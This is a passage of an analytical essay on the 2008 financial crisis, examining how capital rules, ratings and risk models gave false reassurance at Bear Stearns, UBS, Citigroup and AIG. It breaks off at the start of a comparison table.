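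In his original statement, Pickard listed the limit on total debts among the rules that would have restrained Bear Stearns, but if McLean is right about the choice of test, that limit had not applied to the firm for decades. His complaint about haircuts was more accurate. His later article stresses the 100% deduction for securities with no ready market. Under the old rule, a broker-dealer that bought $1 billion of illiquid mortgage securities lost $1 billion of net capital, so it could not build a large position with borrowed money. A model that assigned the same securities a 5% deduction would have let $1 billion of capital support $20 billion of them.

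An investment bank did not have to hold mortgage securities in its broker-dealer. Before 2004 the SEC's capital rule did not apply to the group's other subsidiaries, so a firm that found the rule's capital deductions, or haircuts, too expensive could buy the securities through one of those subsidiaries instead. Estimating how much the old haircuts would have prevented would require knowing which subsidiary held the mortgage positions and whether the firm could have financed them as cheaply in another.

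There is also little sign that the firms needed the extra room. According to McLean, Bear Stearns held seven times the net capital the SEC required in both 2006 and 2007, an excess of more than $3 billion. That implies a requirement of roughly $500 million, the programme's fixed minimum. The $5 billion warning level would have mattered more, but using models could not help firms meet it, because they compared their capital with it before taking haircuts. SEC staff told GAO that firms generally did not take larger positions after joining. Officials at one firm said it had joined to gain another way of measuring its capital, and that its leverage had probably grown because of markets and business opportunities.

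These witnesses had reasons to play down the rule, but the size of the excess capital is harder to dismiss. Lowering the requirement or raising measured capital should matter little to a firm that holds seven times the required amount. Lenders, customers and rating agencies probably demanded more capital than the SEC did. Even Kwak concludes that the change may have contributed to higher leverage, though perhaps not by much, and that nobody can determine the amount.

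Commercial banks, which had faced a leverage ratio since the 1980s, offer a rough comparison. Brown reports that the combined leverage of five large bank holding companies stayed fairly flat between 1998 and 2007, while that of the investment banks rose. This suggests that a real cap might have restrained the investment banks, although they had no such cap before the 2004 rule change. The comparison also overstates the commercial banks' caution, because the ratio ignored the assets in their conduits.

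SEC staff told GAO that they had not imposed a leverage cap because it would have treated every asset as equally risky and encouraged firms to move assets off their balance sheets. They also argued that much of the broker-dealers' leverage came from lending to customers against collateral that both sides revalued every day. This is a reasonable argument about the risk that the collateral loses value, but a broker-dealer also has to renew its own borrowing, which Bear Stearns could not do in March 2008.

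### Bear Stearns and the 10% ratio

Supervision of the parent companies was supposed to make up for the looser haircuts. The SEC Office of Inspector General reviewed that supervision with help from Albert Kyle, a finance professor at the University of Maryland. Its report, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), found that Bear Stearns had complied with the programme's capital and liquidity requirements and still collapsed. The auditors relied on the firm's reported figures without recalculating them.

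As at Northern Rock, low risk weights could give a highly leveraged firm a high capital ratio. With leverage of 30 to 1, an average risk weight of 33% produces a ratio of about 10%, the level at which banking regulators considered a bank well capitalised. If the average weight should have been 66%, the true ratio is about 5%.

SEC supervisors had more than this ratio to go on. They knew before Bear Stearns joined that its holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and exceeded the firm's own internal limits. They knew that its leverage was high. They had also seen serious weaknesses in how it managed mortgage risk:

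- risk managers at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and the department was persistently short of staff;
- they worked so close to the traders that their independence was doubtful;
- formal reviews of the mortgage models came late, and the firm could not or would not update the models as conditions changed.

The supervisors did not require Bear Stearns to cut its leverage or limit its mortgage holdings, and they missed chances to press it to fix the other problems. The Inspector General found no record that they had discussed with the firm a scenario in which the mortgage market became illiquid while the mortgages themselves deteriorated. The SEC had approved Bear Stearns for the programme before the agency's inspectors finished their work.

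After Bear Stearns collapsed, senior officials still described it as sound by the programme's standards. On March 20, 2008, SEC chairman Christopher Cox wrote to the head of the Basel Committee that the firm had failed through "a lack of confidence, not a lack of capital". Lenders had refused it even short-term loans backed by government agency bonds worth more than the loans. Sirri was more self-critical a year later, saying in testimony excerpted in ThinkAdvisor's *SEC What Wasn't Working and Why* (2009) that supervisors "simply did not anticipate" that a well-capitalised securities firm with good assets could suffer a run.

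Sirri's admission is the best evidence in this episode that a risk certificate gave false reassurance. He linked the supervisors' failure to expect a run to their belief that the firm was well capitalised, which rested on a ratio that depended on risk weights and models. The ratio would then have led people to tolerate existing risk, whereas in the popular account the rule led firms to take on more.

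The evidence still falls short of proof. The Inspector General did not try to determine why Bear Stearns collapsed, and stated that it had no specific evidence that the deficiencies it found had contributed. Supervisors may also have held back for reasons unrelated to the capital ratio. The SEC assigned only about three people to each firm, according to RealClearMarkets, while Pickard notes that the banks had thousands of their own. A small team might have been reluctant to challenge a large and profitable firm even if its capital ratio had been alarming. The SEC's trading and markets division rejected three of the 23 recommendations that the Inspector General addressed to it.

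It is also unclear what would have replaced the programme. Without it, no American agency would have supervised the parent companies, and the warnings about Bear Stearns's mortgage holdings might have reached nobody outside the firm. European supervisors might have supervised the companies instead, but they would probably have used the same Basel II ratio. The SEC's failure to act is more serious because the programme gave it more information than it had before.

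### The end of the programme

Cox ended the programme on September 26, 2008, the day after the date on the Inspector General's report. By then, none of the five firms was still an independent investment bank for the SEC to supervise. Cox said in an SEC statement that the crisis had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the supervisors had less authority because firms could leave whenever they liked.

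The programme's voluntary status may explain some of the supervisors' caution, although leaving would have been hard for a firm that needed an approved supervisor to operate in Europe. It does not explain why they failed to plan for the loss of secured funding, or why they approved Bear Stearns before completing the inspection. They could have made both mistakes in a compulsory programme with the same staff and the same measure of capital.

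Cox's decision ended the SEC's supervision of parent companies but left the model-based calculation for broker-dealers in place. When Pickard wrote his article, after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, six of the largest firms still used that calculation, while about 5,000 smaller broker-dealers used the fixed haircuts.

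## UBS, Citigroup and the CDO tranches they kept

Even senior managers at the Swiss bank UBS did not know how much mortgage risk the bank had until August 2007, according to *Subprime Crisis* (2008), a report by the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the country's banking regulator. UBS then held about $50 billion of super-senior tranches, which became its largest single source of loss. A super-senior tranche is the top slice of a CDO. It takes losses only after an AAA tranche below it, so bankers thought it was virtually free of risk.

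### Why banks kept the safest slice

Banks earned fees for creating CDOs, but they had to sell every tranche or keep it. Hedge funds often bought the bottom tranche and other CDOs bought the middle ones. The super-senior tranche was harder to sell because it paid so little interest. For a time banks passed much of its risk to the insurer AIG. When AIG pulled back, the banks increasingly kept the risk themselves, as the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission recounts in *The Madness*, another chapter of its report. The Swiss regulator concluded that, at least late in the boom, the CDO business worked only because banks such as UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup were willing to keep these tranches.

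A low yield can still be profitable for someone who borrows cheaply. UBS had an AA+ rating and lent to all its divisions on the same favourable terms, whatever they bought with the money. Its CDO desk could therefore borrow from the parent company, hold super-senior tranches and earn the small difference between the yield and the borrowing rate. The position had to be very large to be worthwhile. At a hypothetical margin of 0.2 percentage points, $1 billion of tranches would earn $2 million a year and $50 billion would earn $100 million. At $100 million a year, UBS would need more than 200 years to earn back what it lost.

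Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds* quotes UBS telling shareholders in April 2008 that it had bought $20.8 billion of the $50 billion in tranches from other firms. UBS must have found the trade attractive in itself, and was not just stuck with tranches it couldn't sell.

### The hedge at UBS

UBS insured some of its super-senior tranches in full with monoline insurers, which only guarantee bonds and similar debts. Full insurance used up much of the thin margin. For many other tranches, the desk bought protection against only the first 2 to 4% of losses, in trades UBS called AMPS. According to the shareholder report, the desk chose this level from statistical analyses of past price movements and "considered the position as fully hedged".

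Past prices gave little idea of what would happen if losses reached the tranche. Euromoney's *CDOs* reports a Citigroup estimate that, in 2006 and 2007 deals, the super-senior tranche of a CDO made of BBB securities was safe until the CDO had lost 40% of its assets. The table applies this to the BBB tranches in the earlier example, which start to lose money when a mortgage pool has lost 2% and are worthless at 5%. It assumes that every pool suffers the same loss and that a bank holds $1 billion of the super-senior tranche, with protection on the first 3%.

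| Loss on every mortgage pool | Loss on the BBB tranches | Loss on the super-senior tranche | Paid by the hedge | Left with the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 3.5% | 50% | $167 million | $30 million | $137 million |
| 4% | 67% | $444 million | $30 million | $414 million |
| 5% | 100% | $1 billion | $30 million | $970 million |

The hedge covers small losses, but a super-senior tranche backed by BBB securities is unlikely to suffer a small loss. Once losses wipe out the tranches beneath it, another half a percentage point of mortgage losses costs far more than the protection pays. CDOs of higher-rated securities had a similar weakness. Citigroup put the cushion beneath their super-senior tranches at 17.5%, but tranches of other CDOs could make up 20 to 25% of their assets, enough to exhaust the cushion if those tranches became worthless.

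### How the position disappeared from the risk reports

UBS reported its mortgage positions to senior managers net of hedges. It counted a $1 billion tranche with $30 million of protection as hedged and excluded the whole $1 billion from the total. Because the bank gave these positions a VaR of zero, it also left them out of key internal risk reports. Most business lines had no limit on the face value of their holdings. Such a limit would have caught these positions whatever their measured risk.

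UBS also ran stress tests, which were the main tool of its executive board, but the bank built the scenarios from historical statistics and rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. The trade article *UBS report lists failures in risk management* reports that both the VaR figures and the stress tests relied on five good years of data. The size of the hedge was also based on past prices. A manager who saw a reassuring hedge, VaR figure and stress test might have thought that three separate checks confirmed each other, but all three depended on past data.

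UBS relied on the AAA rating instead of examining the mortgages themselves. Its risk systems lacked necessary details about them, such as the year the loans were made. Its risk controllers also treated an AAA super-senior tranche like an AAA company or government bond, although the lower CDO tranches that protect it can be wiped out quickly in a falling market. The bank's internal auditors raised this problem with a senior risk committee after losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, a hedge fund business UBS had set up. The committee asked for a study of whether the investment bank had similar risks, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

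UBS approved AMPS trades one at a time, and began the approval process only after the desk held the tranche. A review of the whole business might have produced a limit on its size, and the bank was preparing one in mid-2007. Where UBS had bought full insurance, the monoline insurer was most likely to fail when the CDOs it had guaranteed lost value. UBS did not allow for this and relied mainly on its internal ratings of the insurers.

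### What UBS refused and what it accepted

Between 2004 and August 2007 the UBS board kept a conservative attitude to risk, and senior managers repeatedly rejected requests for higher risk limits and for some loans to heavily indebted companies. After losing money on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, the bank had preferred sellable securities to loans it could not sell. It even put about $30 billion of its spare cash into asset-backed securities, mostly rated AAA, and wrote down $1.99 billion on them.

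This is good evidence of false reassurance, because the same managers refused risks they recognized and accepted a much larger one that their measures showed as negligible. The comparison is imperfect, since they also believed the securities would be easy to sell, and ratings do not measure that. The CDO desk was convinced it could sell or hedge its $50 billion position at short notice, but that belief rested partly on the AAA grade.

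UBS's own analysts published warnings about subprime loans in early 2007, including a presentation titled "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", though they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. In the second quarter, the fixed-income division added more super-senior tranches and considered requesting higher limits.

UBS wrote down $18.7 billion in 2007, according to FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes*. Half of this came from super-senior tranches, and AMPS trades accounted for about 63% of that half, or some $5.9 billion. *UBS gives a candid account of where it all went wrong*, an article reposted from The Economist, traces about $12 billion of the year's losses to a desk of 35 to 40 people. By the middle of 2008 the bank's write-downs had reached $42.8 billion, including $21.7 billion on super-senior tranches. The super-senior losses were 43% of the $50 billion position,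 while the hedges in many cases covered 2 to 4%.

### Citigroup's liquidity puts

At first, Citigroup sold the top tranches of some of its CDOs by having the CDOs issue commercial paper, as conduits did, instead of long-term AAA bonds. To reassure buyers and rating agencies, Citibank, the group's main commercial bank, sold a promise called a liquidity put. Citibank would buy the new paper if nobody else wanted it or if its interest cost rose above a set level.

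The promise had the same low capital requirement as those that banks made to conduits, so under the 2004 rule Citibank needed only about $1.6 million of capital for a put on $1 billion of paper. Even a hypothetical fee of 0.1% a year would bring in $1 million, a return of more than 60% on that capital. If investors stopped buying the paper, Citibank would have to find the full $1 billion in cash and then hold more capital for the assets it had taken back.

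*The CDO Machine* describes how the puts got through the bank's controls. Citigroup's models put the chance of anyone using them as remote. The committee that approved new products judged them low-risk because the underlying securities were unlikely to default, without considering a general market disruption. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervised Citibank, checked that the bank had a process for reviewing the product but did not examine what the puts could do to its balance sheet. Like Northern Rock's regulator, the committee had assessed default risk but missed funding risk. In 2007 investors stopped buying the commercial paper, and Citibank had to buy all of it.

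### The tranches Citigroup could not sell

Before then, Citigroup's treasury department had capped the puts, and the CDO desk had reached the cap. The desk kept creating CDOs and held more of the super-senior tranches itself. It could have sold them only at a loss, but Citigroup valued them at prices no buyer would pay and did not start writing them down until the autumn of 2007. Richard Bookstaber, a former head of risk management at the company, called this a "hidden subsidy" for the CDO business.

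Citigroup judged that the super-senior tranches of synthetic CDOs (made of credit default swaps instead of bonds) in its trading book needed effectively no capital, because their prices hardly moved. But a steady price is poor evidence of low risk if the bank sets the price itself and can't sell the asset. Like UBS, Citigroup also bought protection on many tranches from monoline insurers and assumed this removed the risk.

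In November 2007, after Citigroup had reported large CDO losses, its regulators noted that the "nature, origin, and size" of its exposure had surprised many senior managers and directors. Their note is better evidence of that ignorance than executives' later statements. Charles Prince, the chief executive, told the Commission that such a highly rated position would not have excited his attention. He also said that dealing with the company's earlier regulatory troubles took up more than half his time.

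If Prince was right that the position would not have caught his attention, a better report would not have led him to cut it, because he would have taken the rating to mean that nothing was wrong. His remark may be self-serving, but it fits how Citigroup approved the puts, and it is unflattering for a chief executive to say he would have overlooked a position of that size.

The holdings had grown to tens of billions of dollars. Erel, Nadauld and Stulz (2012) put Citibank's write-downs on highly rated tranches at $17 billion in the fourth quarter of 2007. Citigroup wrote down another $13 billion in the next quarter, not all of it on CDOs, according to the Star Tribune's *Global business* (2008).

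### Fees, bonuses and the certificates

The simplest rival explanation is that bankers kept the tranches because they were paid to create CDOs. UBS earned about 1.5% of the value of CDOs made from BBB securities, against 0.4% for those made from higher-rated ones, according to the blog post *Great UBS mea culpa* (2008). Citigroup paid its CDO traders for completing deals, regardless of later losses. An unsigned internal document warned that the traders might underprice the liquidity puts to create more CDOs and earn more fees. Citigroup never recovered any pay under its bonus clawback rules. UBS admitted that its pay system provided "insufficient incentives to protect the UBS franchise long-term", as quoted by Lanka Business Online.

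The Swiss Federal Banking Commission disagreed that bonuses explained the losses. It found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks solely to earn more, and said that everything pointed to trust in the bank's risk controls. This conclusion deserves some caution because the regulator relied heavily on UBS's own inquiry, which the bank's general counsel and internal auditors prepared with outside help, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. The regulator also admitted that supervisors had missed the danger. Bonuses can also make bankers careless even if they don't knowingly take reckless risks.

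*Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much* (Erel, Nadauld and Stulz, 2014) estimates what American bank holding companies owned before the crisis. Some large banks held highly rated tranches worth more than their Tier 1 capital, but the typical bank held a trivial amount. Banks with large holdings did not look riskier beforehand by conventional measures, but they did badly in the crisis. Banks that were more active in creating securities tended to hold more of these tranches. The data did not support explanations unrelated to that activity, such as bad incentives or bad risk management.

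These results are evidence against the idea that an AAA rating was enough to make any bank buy. The typical bank saw the same ratings and could use the same low risk weights, yet bought very little. The results are weaker evidence against the bonus explanation, because a comparison of whole banks may miss the pay of one small desk, and only banks that created CDOs would have had such a desk. The sample also leaves out UBS, which is Swiss.

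The 2011 working paper *Why Did U.S. Banks Invest in Highly-Rated Securitization Tranches?* suggested that banks kept tranches to convince investors of their quality, and that the evidence favoured this explanation over regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging business to reduce the capital a bank must hold. The wish to convince investors is harder to apply as an explanation for UBS, because buying $20.8 billion of tranches from other firms would not reassure buyers of its own CDOs.

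Fees and certificates probably worked together, because the fee looked like profit only if keeping the tranche cost almost nothing. Suppose a bank earns $15 million for creating a $1 billion CDO and keeps a $600 million super-senior tranche. If the bank had to hold 8% capital against the tranche and its shareholders wanted a 15% return, that capital would cost $7.2 million a year, which would use up nearly all the fee in two years. With no capital requirement, the bank could count the whole fee as profit and create another CDO.

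A limit on the face value of the tranches would have restrained both a trader who wanted a bonus and a manager who trusted the rating. UBS had discussed limits on the size of its balance sheet since 2005. In March 2007 a senior risk committee rejected hard limits for the time being, and the bank introduced them only in mid-2007.

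## AIG's credit default swaps on super-senior tranches

A bank could pay AIG, the world's largest insurance company by stock market value, to take on the risk of a super-senior tranche. It did so by buying a credit default swap (CDS), a contract whose seller collects a regular fee and pays the buyer if a named debt defaults. A swap on a super-senior tranche paid out for defaults only after losses had wiped out every tranche below it. AIG sold these contracts through AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary with a little over 400 employees at its peak and major operations in Connecticut and London. Joseph Cassano ran the subsidiary from 2002 until early 2008.

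*AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) gives the swaps' notional amounts at the end of 2007, meaning the value of the debt they covered.

| What the swaps covered | Notional amount | Why customers bought them |
|---|---|---|
| Company loans, mainly at European banks | $230 billion | To hold less capital |
| Prime home mortgages, mainly at European banks | $149 billion | To hold less capital |
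| Company debt and CDOs of company loans | $70 billion | Various |
| CDOs of mixed assets, many with subprime mortgages | $78 billion | To remove the risk of the top tranches |

The $78 billion in the last row caused almost all the losses on the swaps.

### Selling a AAA rating

Customers dealt with Financial Products because its parent company guaranteed its promises, and all three rating agencies gave the parent their top rating until March 2005. Only six private-sector American companies had such ratings, according to *The CDO Machine*. Gene Park, a managing director at the subsidiary, told the Commission that banks would not buy "disaster protection" from a seller that the disaster might destroy. AIG therefore both relied on assurances of low risk and provided them. It was reassured by the AAA tranche beneath its own, and a bank that bought its protection could treat the insured tranche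 as almost free of risk.

Insurers must set aside reserves for claims on the policies they sell, but AIG had no such duty for its swaps because American law did not treat them as insurance. Eric Dinallo, who headed New York's insurance department during the crisis, called AIG's AAA rating "illusory" in his *Testimony to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010). AIG had earned the rating through the strength of its insurance companies, but state law reserved their assets for policyholders, so Financial Products could not use them to pay the banks. Dinallo had his own department's record to defend, and his argument slightly overstates the case. The parent still owned the insurers and could sell them, as he acknowledged when he explained how taxpayers might get their money back. But selling an insurer takes months, and AIG could owe cash on the swaps within days.

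The swaps also made AIG more leveraged than its accounts showed. Selling protection on $50 of bonds produces the same gains and losses as borrowing $50 to buy them. When McDonald and Paulson add the $527 billion of swaps to AIG's $1.06 trillion of assets, its leverage rises from about 11 to nearly 17. An outsider would have struggled to work this out before 2007. The term "super senior" appeared four times in AIG's 2006 annual report and 114 times in the 2007 report.

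### Capital relief for European banks

Under Basel I, a bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary company loans, even for a slice of the loans that would lose money only in a catastrophe. AIG's French banking subsidiary, Banque AIG, sold protection on that slice. Since claims on a bank had a risk weight of 20%, a bank that bought the protection needed only $1.60 of capital for every $100 insured. For mortgages, the requirement fell from $4 to $1.60. If these weights applied to the whole $379 billion, the swaps freed about $18 billion of capital, enough to support nearly $230 billion of new company loans.

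*Regulatory Capital Transactions*, an internal AIG memo by Habayeb (2008), shows that Banque AIG based its fee mainly on how much the customer needed capital relief, and little on the risk. The German lender Hypo Real Estate paid 0.3% a year in December 2007, when it was short of capital. Customers ended $54 billion of these swaps in the first two months of 2008, as Basel II began to give them similar relief without AIG's help. Credit markets were in turmoil, and replacing the protection would have cost more than the customers had been paying. Habayeb wrote the memo to justify recording no loss on the swaps, so he had a reason to stress that customers bought them for capital relief. But a bank that wanted protection against defaults is unlikely to have given it up then.

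These swaps clearly acted as a certificate whose effect came from what it permitted. It is less clear that they gave false reassurance. On average, losses on the company loans had to reach 24.7% before AIG's share began to lose money, and the loans had historically lost about 0.01%. In 2008, the worst year of the crisis, AIG recorded a loss of $379 million on this business, or 0.1% of the amount covered.

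But the customers had come to depend on AIG's survival to meet their capital requirements. *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up to monitor the bailouts, lists these foreign banks among the beneficiaries of the rescue. McDonald and Paulson doubt that losing the swaps would have harmed the banks much, because European regulators could have given them time to adjust.

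### Swaps on subprime CDOs

AIG began selling swaps on CDOs of mixed assets in 2003. According to *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (ThinkAdvisor, 2011), AIG covered $54 billion of CDO tranches in 2004 and 2005, and its whole swap business grew from $20 billion in 2002 to $533 billion in 2007. By June 2008, $57.8 billion of its $80.3 billion of CDO swaps involved subprime mortgages.

The deals AIG covered included Adirondack 2005-1, a $1.5 billion CDO that Goldman Sachs created. Mortgage-backed securities were to make up nearly 79% of its assets, and, as usual, the deal depended on an AAA rating for the senior tranches. AIG sold protection on the top two tranches, which totaled $1.34 billion. The other $178 million of bonds would take losses first, giving AIG a cushion of about 12% of the total.

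AIG lost its AAA rating in the spring of 2005, after auditors found that it had manipulated its earnings. The board forced out the chief executive, Hank Greenberg, at that time, and he later said that AIG should have cut back its swap business then. The *Fact Sheet on AIGFP*, which defends Greenberg's record, blames his successors for the subprime swaps. McDonald and Paulson find that AIG did sell more than half of its CDO swaps after the 2005 downgrades. But the fact sheet leaves out that the earnings scandal began under Greenberg, and AIG had been selling the swaps for two years before he left.

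Financial Products recognised that mortgage lending was getting worse. In the *Testimony of Joseph J. Cassano* (2010), Cassano recalled that his head trader raised concerns in mid-2005 and that a team then studied the market. At the end of 2005 the unit decided to stop covering new subprime deals, and it told its customers in February 2006. It completed the deals it had already agreed and kept the existing swaps unhedged, because it believed that the older mortgages came from a time of sounder lending. This belief was wrong for some of the CDOs, because their managers could replace repaid or defaulted loans with new ones, including the especially poor mortgages of 2006 and 2007.

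The decision is also a rough test of how much the CDO market needed AIG. AIG's protection probably helped the market grow, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the market continued without AIG, so by 2006 the AAA ratings and low capital requirements were enough to sustain it.

### What the model estimated

Each proposed swap went first to a credit officer at Financial Products. Gary Gorton, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania and a consultant to the unit, then worked with its analysts on the terms. They used a statistical model to decide how large a cushion AIG needed. Any swap above $250 million also needed approval from a credit committee at the parent company.

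AIG's model estimated losses from defaults. The company's chief risk officer explained in the *Testimony of Robert E. Lewis* (2010) that the model assumed conditions like the worst since the Second World War and found, with 99.85% confidence, that the insured part of a CDO would not lose money. That left each swap with about a one in 670 chance of loss. If AIG had sold 100 such swaps and their losses were independent, the chance of a loss on at least one would have been about 14%. If the losses all depended on the same housing market, AIG would probably lose on none of the swaps or on many at once.

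AIG made no provision for a fall in the market value of the tranches, although its contracts could require it to post cash collateral when that happened. The bank held the collateral as security and had to return it if the tranche recovered. The monoline insurers did not offer collateral because regulators barred them from paying before actual losses occurred. Collateral made AIG's protection more attractive to banks, but it meant that AIG could run out of money before any insured tranche defaulted.

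AIG had to post about $1.16 billion of collateral on various contracts after its 2005 downgrades, and it warned in its annual filing that another downgrade would require more. But it had no specialised committee for liquidity risk until 2007. Financial Products chose a method for estimating the market value of its CDO swaps only in September 2007, when customers were already demanding cash. It adapted the method that Moody's had used to rate CDOs before switching to the Gaussian copula.

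### From a price fall to a collateral call

The collateral terms varied by customer. Goldman Sachs, which had $17.1 billion of swaps in December 2007, could ask for collateral once a tranche had lost 4% of its value, as long as AIG kept a rating in the AA range. For the French bank Société Générale, with $18.6 billion, the threshold was 8%, and that threshold dropped if either AIG or the CDO lost its rating. Royal Bank of Scotland had no threshold.

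Suppose a bank has bought protection from AIG on $1 billion of a super-senior tranche. If the tranche's market value falls by more than 4%, AIG must post collateral equal to the part of the fall above 4%. The table assumes that every mortgage payment due to the tranche arrives on time.

| Event | Market value of the tranche | Threshold | Total collateral AIG owes | New cash due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
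| Price falls by 3% | $970 million | $40 million | $0 | $0 |
| Price falls to 90% | $900 million | $40 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Price falls to 70% | $700 million | $40 million | $260 million | $200 million |
| Agencies downgrade AIG below AA | $700 million | $0 | $300 million | $40 million |

The downgrade costs AIG $40 million even though the tranche's value has not changed since the day before. Rating agencies also consider a company's cash, so a large collateral call can contribute to another downgrade, which leads to another call.

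The market value of the CDOs was open to dispute because they hardly traded. A bank that wanted collateral had to estimate the price, and AIG could argue that the estimate was too low. The contracts usually provided for a poll of other dealers to settle disagreements.

### From the first calls to the rescue

Goldman began to demand collateral in the summer of 2007. On August 9, AIG publicly disclosed its CDO swaps for the first time, on a call with investors. Cassano told them it was hard to see any realistic scenario that would have AIG "losing one dollar in any of those transactions" (quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank). Lewis added that AAA and AA investments would suffer only if house prices fell as far as in a depression. American house prices then had their worst fall since the 1930s.

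AIG disputed the collateral calls, and Cassano later testified that he got every customer with the largest calls to reduce them steeply. Joseph St. Denis, an accountant AIG had hired to improve its reporting, wrote to a House committee that Cassano had excluded him from valuing the swaps for fear that he would "pollute the process". St. Denis resigned in October 2007.

On December 5 Cassano told investors that the swaps had lost an estimated $1.5 billion in value. According to the *AIG Statement Summary* (2010), one of the calculations behind that figure included adjustments of $3.6 billion and $732 million in AIG's favour. In February 2008 AIG's auditors rejected the larger adjustment for lack of evidence and reported a material weakness in the company's controls. Cassano still defended the adjustment in 2010. AIG reported a loss of $11.5 billion on its swaps for 2007, 98% of it on those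 covering CDOs, and Cassano left. National Mortgage News reported that AIG still expected that any losses it actually had to pay would not be material.

The rating agencies downgraded AIG again in May 2008, and in August AIG reported large second-quarter losses. McDonald and Paulson show how the collateral calls on the CDO swaps then grew.

| Date in 2008 | Collateral customers had demanded | Collateral AIG had posted | Shortfall |
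|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| September 12 | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| September 15 | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
| September 16 | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

On Monday, September 15, Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy and all three agencies downgraded AIG, to A or A−. Collateral demands on AIG rose by $8.6 billion, including $5.6 billion from Société Générale. Removing an 8% threshold on all of Société Générale's swaps would explain only about $1.5 billion of its increase, so other contract terms or new prices must have added the rest.

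The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had asked JPMorgan Chase and Goldman to arrange a private rescue, but the attempt failed. On September 16 the New York Fed agreed to lend AIG $85 billion. Total government assistance eventually reached $182 billion.

### Securities lending

Besides the collateral calls, bond lending drained AIG's cash. Its life insurance companies owned large amounts of corporate bonds, which AIG lent to banks and securities firms, usually for a month at a time. The borrowers left cash as security, which AIG invested. When a borrower returned a bond, AIG had to return the cash.

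Lenders of securities normally put much of the cash collateral they receive into assets that are easy to sell. At the end of 2007 AIG had 65% of this cash in securities exposed to house prices and consumer credit, roughly twice the average share that lenders in an industry survey held in similar assets. AIG's lending programme grew from less than $30 billion at the end of 2003 to $88.4 billion in the third quarter of 2007. Another part of AIG bought more of these securities after 2005, just as Financial Products was acting on a warning about mortgage lending and deciding to stop adding subprime risk.

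In September 2008, a growing number of borrowers in AIG's securities lending programme asked for their money back, and AIG could not sell its mortgage securities at an acceptable price. It paid out $5.2 billion on September 15 alone. Over the year, its life insurers lost about $21 billion on the programme. The final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission includes a list of six concerns about AIG from August 2008. Investment losses, mainly from securities lending, come first on the list, and the swap losses and collateral calls come second.

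Dinallo said the lending losses were manageable and would not have made the insurers insolvent as a group. He said state regulators were already working with AIG to wind the programme down when the collateral calls on the swaps made an orderly reduction impossible. McDonald and Paulson's figures partly support him. Without the $19 billion that the rescue put into the life insurers, they would together still have had $3.4 billion of regulatory capital, but eight of the eleven largest would have had negative capital. Each insurer is a separate company with its own policyholders, so the positive total would not have kept those eight solvent.

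### Were the assets sound?

AIG's executives have mostly blamed a shortage of cash. Lewis testified that credit losses "were not actually occurring" when AIG ran out of money, and that prices would have been expected to recover. Cassano thought there would have been "few, if any, realized losses" if the government had not ended the contracts. The government ended them through Maiden Lane III, a company that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York set up in late 2008 to buy the CDOs from AIG's customers. A second company, Maiden Lane II, bought the mortgage securities left over from the lending programme. McDonald and Paulson followed both sets of assets until October 2014.

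| | CDOs that AIG had insured | Securities from the lending programme |
|---|---|---|
| Price the Fed's company paid, as a share of face value | 47% | 53% |
| Securities with write-downs by October 2014 | 59% | 36% |
| Total write-downs as a share of original value | 12% | 5.1% |

Lewis was right about the timing, since McDonald and Paulson find no write-downs on the CDO tranches when the Fed's company bought them. Later write-downs show that these tranches were not "money good", Cassano's phrase for bonds certain to pay in full. They are also evidence against the model, which had put the chance of any loss on an insured tranche at 0.15%, since more than half of the tranches lost money.

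The executives have a better case about the size of the losses. A 12% write-down on $78 billion of swaps would have cost AIG about $9 billion, or a tenth of its equity at the end of 2007. This figure is rough because about a third of the principal was still outstanding in 2014 and could have been written down further. AIG actually lost more than $30 billion on the CDO swaps because the rescue ended them when prices were close to their lowest. Maiden Lane III later earned a return of 35% on the CDOs. With enough cash to wait, AIG might well have survived its CDO swaps.

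But AIG would also have needed to survive everything else. It lost $99.3 billion in 2008, more than the $95.8 billion of equity it had at the start of the year. Some of that loss reflected prices depressed by panic, so it does not show whether AIG was insolvent in September. McDonald and Paulson conclude that AIG had both solvency and liquidity problems, which fits the evidence better than the executives' account.

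### The banks that relied on AIG

Goldman's chief risk officer, Craig Broderick, told the Commission that AIG had "ticked all the boxes" as a seller of protection, including a high rating and apparent expertise. Goldman also insisted on collateral, so it did not rely on the rating alone. If AIG had gone bankrupt on September 16, its customers would have kept the $22.4 billion they already had, lost most or all of the $11.4 billion they were still waiting for, and been left with uninsured CDOs.

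Six banks accounted for $10 billion of that shortfall. Société Générale's share, the largest, was 7.6% of its equity, a loss it could have absorbed. Selling assets to restore their previous leverage would have been more dangerous, because the six banks would have had to sell about $312 billion in a falling market. Other lenders would not have known which banks were exposed, or by how much.

The rescue paid every customer in full. McDonald and Paulson estimate that the banks with CDO swaps gained at least $17.7 billion in collateral that AIG could not otherwise have paid, far less than the $62 billion reported in some news stories. The Congressional Oversight Panel criticised the government for not pressing the banks to accept less. Timothy Geithner, who led the New York Fed at the time, testified that paying less would not have stopped the panic. By June 2010, according to the Panel, access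 to government money had raised AIG's credit rating by five levels.

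## What the financial cases share, and how much of the crisis they explain

Northern Rock, UBS and AIG were in different businesses and got into trouble in different ways, but in each case someone could cite a low estimate of the risk. The table compares the six cases, and its last column grades the evidence that the certificate raised exposure, not how wrong the certificate was.

| Certificate | Who issued it | Who relied on it | What it allowed | Was it wrong? | Evidence that it raised exposure |
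|---|---|---|---|---|---|
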